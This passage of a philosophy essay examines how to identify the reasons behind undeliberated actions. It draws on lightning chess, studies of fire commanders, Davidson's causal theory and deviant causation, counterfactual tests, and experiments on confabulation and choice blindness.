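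Dreyfus makes the opposite mistake when he infers that an agent had no reasons because she experienced none. *Troubles with anti-intellectualism* argues that he and the people he criticises both assume we can use our understanding only by making explicit judgements. A lightning chess player has no time to make them, so Dreyfus concludes that she plays without using her understanding. Hempel's argument about undeliberated acts has the same weakness. If the grandmaster would have reached for a different piece had his queen been under attack, then the queen's safety influenced his move, even if he had no experience of considering it.

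Another contributor to the collection, Joseph Rouse, suggests that Dreyfus and McDowell are answering different questions. Dreyfus asks whether concepts were actually involved in making the move, and McDowell asks whether we can properly assess it by the standards of chess. Both could then be right, since Irina's move may be a blunder whether or not she had any thoughts about it. But if McDowell is claiming only that we can assess the move this way, his claim does not help explain why she moved as she did, since we can assess the beginner's knight move by the same standards.

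The philosopher Barbara Montero thinks both men have the facts wrong. In an article for Oxford University Press (2016), she describes asking four strong players to think aloud during one-minute games. They doubted they could do it without slowing down too much, though they said they think all the time while playing. In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Montero (2018) concludes that even these games involve conscious deliberation, based on two small studies, players' reports and theoretical arguments. The evidence is suggestive, but four players is a small sample, and having to think aloud may lead people to do some thinking they would otherwise have skipped. *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, a commentary on earlier work by Montero and the chess player Cory Evans, takes a middle position in which experts combine intuition with deliberate search.

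If Montero is right, lightning chess is a poor example of acting without deliberation. Even Dreyfus's grandmaster may have chosen his move while his opponent was thinking, and then only carried out that decision when his turn came. This would weaken Dreyfus's case, but not the regress arguments. A player who deliberates for half a second still has to look at one part of the board first, and she can't have deliberated about every choice of where to look.

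### Fire commanders

Fire officers also have to decide quickly, with more at stake than chess players. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 incidents. They asked for incidents that had been challenging or unusual. Most were fires, but there were also two rescues and a gas leak.

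The interviews usually lasted about two hours. An officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then reviewed it with him, drew up a timeline, and asked what he had known at each point, what else he could have done and why he chose as he did. They identified 156 decision points, moments at which an officer could have taken a different course. By the officers' estimates, 132 of these decisions took less than a minute.

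Klein and his colleagues expected to hear about difficult choices between options, but the officers rarely described any. The researchers found evidence that an officer had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases (they count 18 in one place and 16 in another). In over 80% of cases, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and had known at once what it called for. The officers often said they had not made decisions at all.

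Every firefighter knows to get out if the roof is about to collapse. But Klein and colleagues note that this rule is little use to someone who cannot tell when that is about to happen. In one fire at a plastics factory, the crew reported that part of the roof felt spongy. Their commander went up to check, because all roofs can feel spongy to people without much experience, and then ordered everyone off. He had learned to feel the difference by walking on many roofs and, as Ryle would have expected, no further rule could have taught him to do so.

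However, the study counted comparisons between options, and people can deliberate without making any, so its results do not show that the officers acted without deliberation in nearly nine cases out of ten. One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman dangling from the supports of a sign on a motorway bridge. He thought of using a harness, but it fastened at the front and she was lying face down. He imagined his crew turning her over and saw that this would put them all in danger. He then thought of a rescue strap, which had the same drawback, and tried without success to think of another way to use it. Finally he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which could be fastened from behind. This took less than a minute. He considered the options one at a time, without comparing them, but he was plainly weighing considerations before he acted.

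The percentage also depends on what the researchers counted as a decision. Officers usually could not think of anything else they might have done. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes had to suggest an alternative themselves. If they had counted only the moments when the officer himself saw an alternative, they would have found fewer decision points, and a larger share of those would have involved comparing options.

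The study also relied on the officers' memories. Nineteen of the incidents had happened within the past year, but eleven were more than three years old. An officer who had briefly considered two options during a fire could easily have forgotten one of them by the time of the interview. He might also have wanted to seem like someone who just knows what to do. The researchers tried to avoid leading the officers towards their own conclusion by asking first for signs of deliberate choice, and asking about other ways of deciding only when they found none. But they did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way, and they accept that introspection gives only indirect evidence of how people think. We can trust the broad finding, that experienced officers seldom remember choosing between options, more than the exact figure.

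Retrospective interviews are even weaker evidence of what an officer was responding to. One officer had led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire, at the back, but the water did not have the effect he expected. He noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet, and although he had no idea what was going on, he suddenly ordered everyone out. Within a minute of their leaving, the floor collapsed into the basement, where the fire had been.

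The officer attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and his colleagues think he was responding to a mismatch, because in a normal house fire, high heat comes with noise, and water on the source of the fire has an effect. If they are right, he acted on considerations he could not give as his reason, so McDowell's master, who can explain her moves, is not a model for every expert. Their account fits everything the officer remembered, but it is a reconstruction. The interview does not establish whether he would have stayed inside if the house had been just as hot but noisy.

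## What makes an unspoken reason the agent's actual reason

Tom is leaving work when his colleague Greg pulls up and offers him a lift home. "No thanks, I'll walk," says Tom, almost before Greg has finished the question. He has two good reasons to refuse. His doctor has told him to take more exercise, and Greg drives so carelessly that Tom spent their last journey gripping the seat. An explainer could reconstruct a calculation from either reason:

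| Exercise | Safety |
|---|---|
| Tom wants more exercise. | Tom wants to get home unhurt. |
| If he refuses the lift, he will walk two miles. | If he accepts the lift, a dangerous driver will take him home. |
| So the thing to do is to refuse. | So the thing to do is to refuse. |

Tom went through neither calculation, but he had all the beliefs and aims that appear in both. Suppose he refused because of Greg's driving, and the doctor's advice played no part. The second calculation then explains his refusal and the first does not, although both fit it. More evidence about his beliefs and aims would not help us choose between them, since we already know he had both sets. Knowing that he is rational, or that he tends to do what his doctor tells him, would not help either. He could have that tendency and still have refused for another reason, just as the man on the train tended to get off at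 his own station but got off this time to greet his friend.

### Reasons as causes

"Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), holds that the reason for which Tom refused is the one that caused him to refuse. In this paper, a reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards acts of a certain kind, such as a desire, a moral principle or a passing urge, and a belief that the act is of that kind. Tom wants to avoid dangerous journeys and believes that refusing will let him avoid one. He also wants exercise and believes that refusing will get him some. Each pair would make sense of the refusal from his point of view, but only one led him to refuse. Davidson thinks that when we say someone acted *because* he had a reason, we mean "because" in the causal sense, as when we say that a plate broke because it had a crack.

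Many philosophers at the time held instead that we explain an act by placing it in a wider pattern of aims, customs and circumstances. Davidson replies with an example from one of them, A. I. Melden. A driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows how to do it, and raises his arm. The pattern is complete, but he may have raised his arm to wave to somebody. Davidson says that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", his causal view is the only one that promises to account for the connection between the reason and the act. This is a challenge to other accounts rather than a proof, so its strength depends on how well they deal with people like Tom.

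Davidson lists Dray's *Laws and Explanation in History* among the books he is arguing against, but Dray accepted that standing conditions can be causes, and Davidson agrees with him that we can explain an act without knowing any law about acts of that sort. Suppose the hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes the catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Some law presumably covers the two events, but it won't be about newspapers, and it probably won't be about hurricanes or catastrophes either. Similarly, Tom's worry about Greg's driving can cause his refusal even if no law connects worries with refusals.

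This account suits snap decisions because a cause need not be an episode of reasoning. Melden had challenged his opponents to name the mental event that makes a driver signal. Davidson answers that at some moment the driver notices his turn coming up, and that is when he signals. The driver need not be aware of noticing it. Colonel Pike already wanted to keep the enemy off the west bank when the scout's message gave him the belief that tanks were coming. If the desire and belief caused his order, they explain it, whether or not he reasoned from one to the other. Because the explanation cites a desire and a belief that Pike really had, Davidson can reject the fiction objection's premise that a rational explanation cites a calculation to account for the act.

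Causation also helps explain why learning someone's reason is so informative. In a 1976 paper on Hempel, Davidson imagines that Ada presses the seven, the two, the nine and the cube root key on her calculator because she wants the cube root of 729. People act on only a tiny fraction of the reasons they have. If we learned only that people with Ada's desire occasionally press those keys, we would understand why she pressed them about as well as we understand why a coin landed heads four times in a row, which also happens occasionally. We understand her much better than that, and Davidson thinks this is because we take her desire and belief to have caused her to press the keys.

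### Reasoning the agent could have done

Davidson returned to acts without deliberation in "Intending" (1978). His example is a cook who adds sage to a stew to improve its taste. The cook may not have reasoned about it, but he must have attitudes and beliefs from which he *could* have reasoned that adding sage was desirable, if he had been aware of them and had the time. He could have reasoned that improving the taste is desirable, that sage will improve it, and that adding sage is therefore desirable.

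This sounds like the calculation that Dray thinks the agent would have made with more time, but Davidson considers only what follows from attitudes the agent already had. The difference matters for Marta, the picture dealer, who would not have bid if she had stopped to think. She wanted a picture she could sell at a profit and believed this one was cheap. She could have concluded from these attitudes that there was something to be said for bidding. Further thought would have changed her mind, but that doesn't matter for identifying her reason. Davidson's condition also rules out the rival bidder from the London gallery as a reason, because Marta did not yet know about the rival.

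The condition still lets in Marta's customer who collects river scenes and both of Tom's reasons. Davidson does not expect it to rule them out. The cook might want a tastier stew and believe that sage would help, yet put sage in only because someone jogged his hand or because he mistook it for parsley. So the reasoning an agent could have done gives us candidate reasons, and the agent's actual reason is the one that caused the act. Dray's hypothetical calculations had to both supply the candidates and pick out the actual reason, which is partly why they give conflicting answers about Marta.

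### The climber

Causation is not quite enough. In an example of Davidson's, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. His desire and belief would make sense of letting go, and they cause him to let go, but he does not do it for that reason, and need not have done it intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation.

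In some deviant cases, the causal chain takes an unexpected course outside the agent. In one that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that an agent does something intentionally only if events roughly follow the course that his practical reasoning would set out. This may rule out the gunman's case, since he would have planned to kill his victim with the bullet, not a stampede. But it doesn't rule out the climber's, because the rope slips from his hands just as he would have planned. We could also require that the climber's thought first make him *want* to loosen his hold, but that want might unnerve him too. Davidson concludes that the attitudes must cause the act "in the right way", and admits that he despairs of spelling out what the right way is.

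A reason can cause an action in the right way even if the agent has not reasoned from it. Pike did no such reasoning before he gave his order, but he still blew up the bridge to stop the tanks. Reasoning does distinguish a callous climber, who tells himself that he would be safer without the other man and then opens his hands, from the unnerved climber. But if we made it a condition of acting for a reason, we would have to deny that Pike acted to stop the tanks, and the causal account would be open to the over-intellectualisation objection after all.

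Bill Brewer, a philosopher at King's College London, has a better diagnosis. The climber's attitudes give him a reason to let go and cause him to do so, but their being a reason makes no difference to what happens. Any equally upsetting thought would have loosened his grip.

What the callous climber does depends on what he thinks will serve his purpose, while the unnerved climber's loosening grip does not. Suppose each had believed that he could release the rope only by pressing a catch on his belt. The callous climber would have pressed the catch. The unnerved climber would have been just as horrified by the idea of releasing the rope, and his hands would still have slackened on it. Philosophers often appeal to differences of this kind to exclude deviant causation.

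In *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009), Michael Smith argues that anyone who makes this appeal is already relying on the agent's capacity to fit means to ends, as well as on the desire and the belief. The agent has to exercise this capacity in the act itself. Having it isn't enough, since the unnerved climber may have it too, and might have used it a minute later to decide to let go. Smith concludes that Hempel was right to include the agent's rationality as a separate premise in Schema R, his general form for explanations by reasons.

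Davidson had rejected that premise. People who lack Hempel's trait of rationality also act for reasons, though often bad ones, so explaining their acts can't require the trait. We might instead call someone rational with respect to a single desire and belief at a particular moment. Davidson doubts that we could test whether people who are rational in this sense act on that desire and belief. He thinks that saying they do merely states part of what we mean by calling an act rational.

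His criticism of the trait is sound. The unnerved climber may be very rational, and if letting go was the rational thing to do, Schema R would lead us to expect him to let go, without indicating that he did so from fright. But Smith can give up the trait and keep the exercise of the capacity. Even if we can't frame an empirical law about that exercise, it distinguishes the callous climber from the unnerved one, which their desires and beliefs do not. It also helps with Marta, whose bid Schema R could not explain because she had forgotten her limit. She was still fitting a means to an end, since she would have waved her catalogue if that were how people bid at that auction.

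Smith thinks the capacity extends further than this. In his example, John wants to be healthy and believes that flexing either his biceps or his triceps would improve his health. If John is fully rational about means and ends, he will be equally inclined to do either exercise when they are equally good for him, and less inclined to do whichever is less good. This is a reasonable ideal, but people can fall well short of it and still act for a reason. Pike, for example, gave the order to blow up the bridge because he wanted to stop the tanks, even though he hadn't compared it with any alternative.

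### The order in an action

G. E. M. Anscombe, another philosopher on Davidson's list of opponents, thought Aristotle's account of practical reasoning describes an order that is there whenever people act with an intention. In section 42 of *Intention* (1957), she says it would generally be absurd to take the account as a description of what goes on in people's minds.

We find this order by asking "why?". In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is filling the tank that supplies a house, and asked again, he says he is poisoning the people who live there. He knows that someone has poisoned the well. He is doing only one thing, and each answer gives a new description of it that shows the point of the previous one. In reverse order, the answers look like a calculation from an end to the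 means, though he may never have made that calculation.

Davidson also thinks that we explain an act under one description but not others. In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are one act, but his desire to turn on the light does not explain why he alerted the prowler. Anscombe could say that the prowler has no place in the order, because someone unaware of him would not mention him in reply to "why?".

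Anscombe would answer the fiction objection by denying that the explainer is reporting an event in the agent's past. We can divide a sentence into subject, verb and object even if the speaker has never heard of grammar, and our analysis is not a fiction just because the speaker didn't carry it out. Similarly, when we say that Pike gave an order to destroy the bridge, and destroyed the bridge to stop the tanks, we describe how his act was organised. This is a good answer, and it requires even less of the agent than Davidson's does. In his later work, Davidson held that intending to do something involves judging unconditionally that it is desirable. *What is the content of an intention in action?* agrees with Anscombe that this wrongly treats practical reasoning as an attempt to find out whether some proposition is true. If she is right, Pike could give his order for a reason without first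 judging that he ought to give it.

It is less clear how Anscombe would deal with an agent whose answer is sincere and false. Suppose Tom says he refused the lift for the exercise, and believes it, but gets on a bus two minutes later. He has also accepted lifts from several other colleagues since he saw the doctor. It would then be hard to believe that exercise was his reason. If his answer *made* exercise his reason, he could not be mistaken, but Anscombe does not have to say that it does. She can say that the order lies in what he does, and that his answers usually reveal it because people usually know what they are doing without observing themselves. Catching the bus doesn't fit the order of someone walking for exercise.

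This works well for acts that go on for some time. The man at the pump may stop when the tank is full, or he may go back to the well to check that the water is still poisonous, and we would learn something about his purpose from either. But Tom's refusal is over in a second. If no bus comes, he will walk home whichever reason he had, and perhaps nothing else he does that evening favours one answer over the other. If so, either there is no fact about which reason he acted on, or the fact lies in something besides the order of his actions.

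Davidson finds it easier to say what Tom is wrong about. He imagines someone who is poisoning Charles and wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive made him do it, particularly as one is more pleasant to admit. Davidson agrees that we generally know our own reasons without evidence, but sees nothing to stop us from knowing a cause in the same way. When we are wrong about our reason, we have named a desire that we had but that did not move us.

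### Replies to Davidson

*Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning the earlier consensus that reasons are not causes. It adds that many people now regard the causal view as obviously true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as the dominant position. Some philosophers still reject it or think it leaves out something important.

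Sandis (2015) argues in *One Fell Swoop* that Davidson damaged the philosophy of action by dismissing so many opponents at once. These opponents were all suspicious of attempts to understand human beings on the model of natural science, but they disagreed about much else and drew valuable distinctions that later philosophers have largely ignored. The complaint is fair. Dray, for example, did not think that reasons and causes exclude each other. But Sandis also grants that an important insight about explanation lay behind Davidson's attack. Anyone who wants to revive the older views still has to say what distinguishes the reason Tom acted on from the one he merely had.

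Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, complains that Davidson's answer makes it hard to see what role the agent's own reasons play. If Tom honestly told us his reason, he would talk about Greg's driving, not about his own belief and desire. On her account, we explain what someone did by saying that he took certain considerations to settle the question of whether to do it, and so formed an intention, which he carried out. This describes Colonel Harding very well, but it describes Tom only if he can settle a question without consciously raising it. Perhaps he can, but then we need to know what makes it true that he settled it by Greg's driving and not by the doctor's advice. Davidson will say that we need a cause to explain this.

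Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks philosophers should stop trying to rescue the causal theory from cases like the climber's and start from the idea that we act when we are in control. He develops Harry Frankfurt's suggestion that a driver whose car is coasting downhill is guiding it as long as he is ready to brake or steer, even if he does nothing because he is happy with its speed and direction. The unnerved climber has no such control over his hands. This neatly explains why his letting go wasn't intentional, without any account of the right kind of cause.

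However, Tom was in control of his refusal whichever reason he had. Guidance may distinguish acts from mishaps, but to tell which reason he acted on, we also need to consider what would have led him to change his answer.

### Taking a reason away

Whatever we think a reason is, it seems natural to test whether it was at work by imagining the situation without it. For Tom, the counterfactual test would go like this:

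1. Describe the act. Tom refuses Greg's offer at ten past six.
2. Choose a consideration, and take it away as Tom saw it. He acted on what he believed about Greg's driving, so we remove the belief, whether or not it is true.
3. Keep everything else as it was, as far as possible, including the doctor's advice.
4. Work out whether Tom would still have refused.
5. Restore the first consideration, remove the other, and ask again. Then remove both.

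There are several possible results:

| Without the worry about Greg's driving | Without the doctor's advice | Without either | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom accepts | Tom refuses | Tom accepts | He refused because of the driving. |
| Tom refuses | Tom accepts | Tom accepts | He refused for the exercise. |
| Tom accepts | Tom accepts | Tom accepts | It took both reasons to make him refuse. |
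| Tom refuses | Tom refuses | Tom accepts | Either reason would have been enough. |
| Tom refuses | Tom refuses | Tom refuses | Something else would have been enough. |

The fourth row is difficult because three different cases would give the same results. Tom may have refused because of the driving, though if it had not worried him he would have remembered the doctor's advice a moment later and refused anyway. He may have refused for the exercise, but would otherwise have refused because of the driving. Or he may have refused for both reasons together. It would be a mistake to conclude that neither reason moved him because he would have refused without it, just as it would be a mistake to deny that a stone broke a window because another stone just behind it would have broken it anyway.

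Davidson discusses a similar problem about freedom, in which a man chooses to do something that outside forces would have made him do anyway. Davidson points out that if they had made him do it, he would not have done it intentionally, so whether he acted intentionally still depended on his choice. We can't say this about Tom, because he would have refused just as intentionally for the other reason.

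We could describe the act more precisely, as the researchers did when they looked at how fielders ran. If Tom would have hesitated had he refused because he wanted the exercise, then his worry about the driving explains why he answered at once. But the more precise the description, the more things affect whether the act fits it. Tom would have spoken more loudly on a noisier street, but the quietness of the street was not his reason for refusing. A precise description helps only if we already have some idea how someone acting on one reason would behave differently from someone acting on the other.

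Dray's standard for the Newcastle strike was that the agents would not have had enough reason to act without the cited considerations. This standard does worse with reserve reasons. Tom would still have enough reason to refuse if we took away either Greg's driving or the doctor's advice, so by this standard neither consideration explains his refusal. The result would be the same even if Tom always ignored his doctor, because the standard concerns what he had reason to do, not what he would have done.

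The test can also fail because the change alters too much. If Greg had been a careful driver, he and Tom might have shared a car for years, and Greg would not have needed to ask. If the doctor had said nothing, Tom might have brought his own car. So we should make the change as small and as late as we can. For instance, just as Greg makes the offer, Tom might see that Greg's sister, a very careful driver, is at the wheel. But she is a stranger to Tom, so he might refuse out of shyness or accept out of politeness.

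Some reasons cannot be removed from an agent by a small imagined change. Bismarck wanted a German empire under Prussian leadership, and this was one of his reasons for publishing the edited telegram. To imagine him without that aim, we may have to imagine someone who would never have directed Prussian policy and so would have had no telegram to edit. We can more easily ask what Bismarck would have done if the chief of the General Staff had advised waiting a year. The answer might show whether the military advice mattered to him, but it would not test the role of his main purpose.

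An act can depend on a consideration that was not the agent's reason for it. The unnerved climber would have kept hold of the rope if he had not wanted to be rid of the other man, or had not realised that letting go would achieve this. So his desire and his belief both pass the test, although he did not let go for that reason. To detect such cases, we have to take considerations away and also change what the agent believes about the means, as we did by imagining a catch on the climber's belt.

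Philosophers who accept these limits can still disagree about what the test shows. Hempel would treat the results as evidence of Tom's dispositions. If Tom would have accepted a lift from a careful driver, he was not disposed to refuse lifts for the sake of exercise, and we can leave exercise out of the explanation. But if either reason alone would have been enough for him to refuse, Tom had both dispositions, and Hempel has no further basis for choosing between them.

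For Davidson, the results are evidence about causes, and there can be a fact about which desire moved Tom even when the test can't detect it, though it isn't obvious what else could. Davidson believes that every mental event is also a physical event, but he denies that strict laws connect mental descriptions to physical ones, and he argues that even complete knowledge of a person's brain wouldn't let us skip the work of interpreting him. We would still have to judge Tom's motive by how it fits with the rest of what he says and does.

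Smith would see a closer connection between the test and what it tests for. If someone's act would have varied in the right way with his beliefs about how to get what he wants, that is a large part of what it is to fit means to ends, not just a sign of it. This is persuasive about the two climbers, but it doesn't help when either reason would have been enough. Tom can then fit means to both of his ends, and Smith needs a way to say which capacity he used.

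Anscombe could use the test to find out whether Tom is avoiding Greg's car or going for a walk. She need not worry so much about reserve reasons, because if Tom had acted for another reason, that would have been a different act. And if nothing in his behaviour or his honest answers favours one reason, she can say that there is no definite answer about which reason he acted on. Davidson cannot say this so easily, because it seems that each pair of attitudes either helped cause the refusal or did not.

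She may be right about some snap decisions. Tom might have known at once that he didn't want the lift, and his refusal might have had no more to do with Greg's driving than with the exercise. But suppose he felt sick at the memory of their last journey when he saw Greg's car, and said no while still thinking of it. Then it is hard to believe that there is no fact about why he refused, even if he would also have refused for the sake of his health.

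The easiest way to run the test is to ask Tom whether he would have accepted a lift from somebody else. That may work if he has no settled opinion about why he refused. But if he sincerely thinks he refused for the exercise, he will probably infer that he would have refused anyone, and his answer will reflect the same mistake. A better way would be to see what he does the next time a careful driver offers him a lift.

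## What experiments show about reasons given after the act

Suppose Tom sincerely says that he refused the lift because he wanted the exercise, when in fact Greg's driving put him off. He is confabulating, but we know this only because we stipulated the real cause. To detect confabulation in real people, psychologists have to know something about the cause of an act that the agent does not know.

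### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) report that the position of clothes affected how people judged them in what looked like consumer surveys in shops. In one survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

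The reasons people gave may still have explained their choices. Suppose a woman said she chose the last pair of stockings because it had the finest weave. All the weaves were the same, but a false belief can explain an act, as Louis XIV's belief about an English civil war did. Perhaps stockings seem slightly finer to someone who has already handled three other pairs. If so, the last pair's position led her to think its weave was the finest, and she chose it for that reason. She would be right about her reason and wrong only to deny that position had any effect.

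Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest that people may instead have gone along the row from left to right, switching to each new pair if it was as good as the one before. Anyone who does this with identical stockings will end up with the pair on the right, without caring where it is. In that case, neither the fine weave nor the position was the woman's reason. We can't tell from the survey which account is correct, because they all predict that people will favour the right.

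A philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks's article adds that the survey was almost bound to produce confabulation. The philosopher argues that because the stockings did not differ, nobody had a good basis for preferring one pair, so any reason they gave would be wrong. This goes a little too far, since people may have had bad reasons and reported them correctly. But the philosopher's comparison to judging people's colour vision by testing it in dim light is fair. We shouldn't assume that people who misreport their reasons when they have no good ones will do as badly when they have them.

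*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection differently, arguing that sceptics confuse a mental process with its causes. The woman might be aware of making her decision without knowing what caused it. This may be right about introspection, but it doesn't show whether her stated reason explains her choice. If Davidson is right, the reason explains the choice only if it was one of the causes.

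Nisbett and Wilson also ran studies without identical options. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. Learning a relevant pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

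These answers may have been more accurate than they seem. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer anyway, then so would roughly half of those who gave it after learning the word pair. For them, "my mother uses Tide" might be the correct explanation. The others may have needed both the word pair and their mother's detergent to think of Tide. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may often have been right to say something else mattered more. Comparing groups is one way to run the counterfactual test, but it does not show which students would have answered differently without the pair.

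An older experiment by Norman Maier is harder to explain away. Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one of the cords swinging, and they usually realised within 45 seconds that they could tie a weight to a cord and use it as a pendulum. Some of them had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that he had found did not help anyone solve the problem. These people all said that the twirling had helped them, and denied that the swinging cord had helped at all.

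### What an outsider would have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson think when people explain themselves, they usually judge what a plausible cause would be instead of remembering what happened in their minds. If we ask a woman why she enjoyed a party, she may ask herself why people enjoy parties, check that her worst enemies weren't there, and say she liked the people. This is close to Dray's view that agents may have to construct a calculation for their own unreflective acts just as anyone else would. But Dray offers this as a way to understand what we did, whereas Nisbett and Wilson use it to explain our mistakes about why we did it.

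Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant in four ways and said how each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how details like these would influence them. In this table of the results, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship:

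| What the women rated | Their reports compared with the real effects | Their reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but outsiders could guess this just as well. For the other ratings, the women were wrong in much the same way as the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on common beliefs about what affects people's judgements, and that these beliefs happen to be correct about intelligence.

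The figures are striking, but each compares only five averages, one for each detail, and an average cannot show whether a particular woman knew what had influenced her. Agreement with outsiders also does not prove that someone is guessing. A driver who says she stopped because the light was red may know this, even though any stranger would have said the same. Nisbett and Wilson propose counting a report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. This is a sensible rule about evidence, but a person whose report fails it may still know her reason.

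They also accept that people have private knowledge of what they were paying attention to and what they were trying to do, which matters for rational explanation. Ruth, who knocked over her wine glass to stop her husband giving away the surprise party, knew that she was trying to interrupt him. Nothing in these studies suggests that she could easily be wrong about that. The women who read the file were mistaken about what had affected their judgements of somebody, not about what they were trying to achieve.

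### Defending the wrong choice

In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues say that Nisbett and Wilson's article was very widely cited but that no research programme had continued its work. They offer one, based on a conjuring trick that could reveal confabulation in individual people.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but three times with each person he used a hidden card to hand over the other face instead. People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when the count included those who said later that they had noticed.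 They noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Some people then gave reasons that applied only to the face they had not chosen. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he had picked her for her dark hair, which cannot have been his reason. Other answers fit the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many answers were general enough to apply to either woman, so it is impossible to tell whether they were confabulations.

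Raters who did not know which choices the experimenter had switched found that people explained switched and unswitched choices with equal confidence, detail and emotion. So a confident, detailed explanation may still be false. The result does not support the radical reading the researchers mention, that confabulation might be normal and we would need special evidence to believe that a report was true. If we can't tell forged banknotes from real ones, it doesn't follow that most banknotes are forged. The experimenter had also misled people about which face they had chosen, which seldom happens outside the laboratory.

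Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it, though politeness could have kept them quiet in the interviews too. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom later found the effect with abstract patterns as well as faces, and reported that people often remembered the switched picture as the one they had chosen. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found the reverse mistake. When people reached the outcome they wanted by making the wrong movement, they very confidently rejected it.

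All of these studies involved members of the original group, but other researchers have found choice blindness too. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some of the choices an expert interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen. With this help, people detected 80% of the switches. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that we can become aware of how we decide if we use the right method. They may be right, but people who had spent longer thinking about a face may simply have remembered it better.

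### The shovel and the chicken shed

In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe a patient known as P.S. Surgeons had treated the patient's severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. After this operation, the left half, which usually controls speech, receives visual information only from the right of the point the patient is looking at. The right half receives it only from the left of that point.

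The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half of P.S.'s brain and a snowy scene to the right half, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

This is a good reason to choose a shovel, but almost certainly not why he chose it, because the half of his brain that guided his left hand had seen snow and no claw. Gazzaniga came to believe that the left half contains an "interpreter", which makes up explanations for what a person does, and that people with intact brains have one too.

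He and his colleagues reported similar answers from other patients, but very few people have had the operation, and those who have it usually have a long history of epilepsy. More seriously, the half of P.S.'s brain that controlled his speech had no information about the snow, so his answer shows what people may say when they lack the information they need, but not how often the rest of us lack it.

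It isn't clear that P.S. was explaining his own act. If the operation had left him with two minds, one was explaining what the other had done, much as an onlooker might. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two split-brain patients who could report, in words or with either hand, where something had appeared on either side of their visual field. They concluded that such patients still have a single consciousness. If they are right, P.S. was giving a false account of himself. But the two patients could not compare pictures shown on opposite sides, so the two halves of each brain were not sharing all their information.

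### Choices people can explain

The philosopher who objected to the stocking survey thought it would be very difficult to design a fair test. Researchers would need people who had reasons for what they did, and would need to know what those reasons were. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, come close by having each person make a hundred choices and working out from those choices what mattered to that person.

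In their first two studies, people chose between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, including size, the quality of the kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. On the standard model, the value of a home to someone is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉,

where each *x* measures how the home does on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight that the person gives to that attribute. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.2 and everything else nothing. One home scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their values to her are 0.695 and 0.555, so she chooses the first. Someone who cared only about kitchens would choose the second. After a hundred choices, the researchers could estimate each person's weights, and whether the person had used a shortcut such as looking at a single attribute. Only 40% of people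 fitted the standard model best. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they probably underestimated how well people knew themselves.

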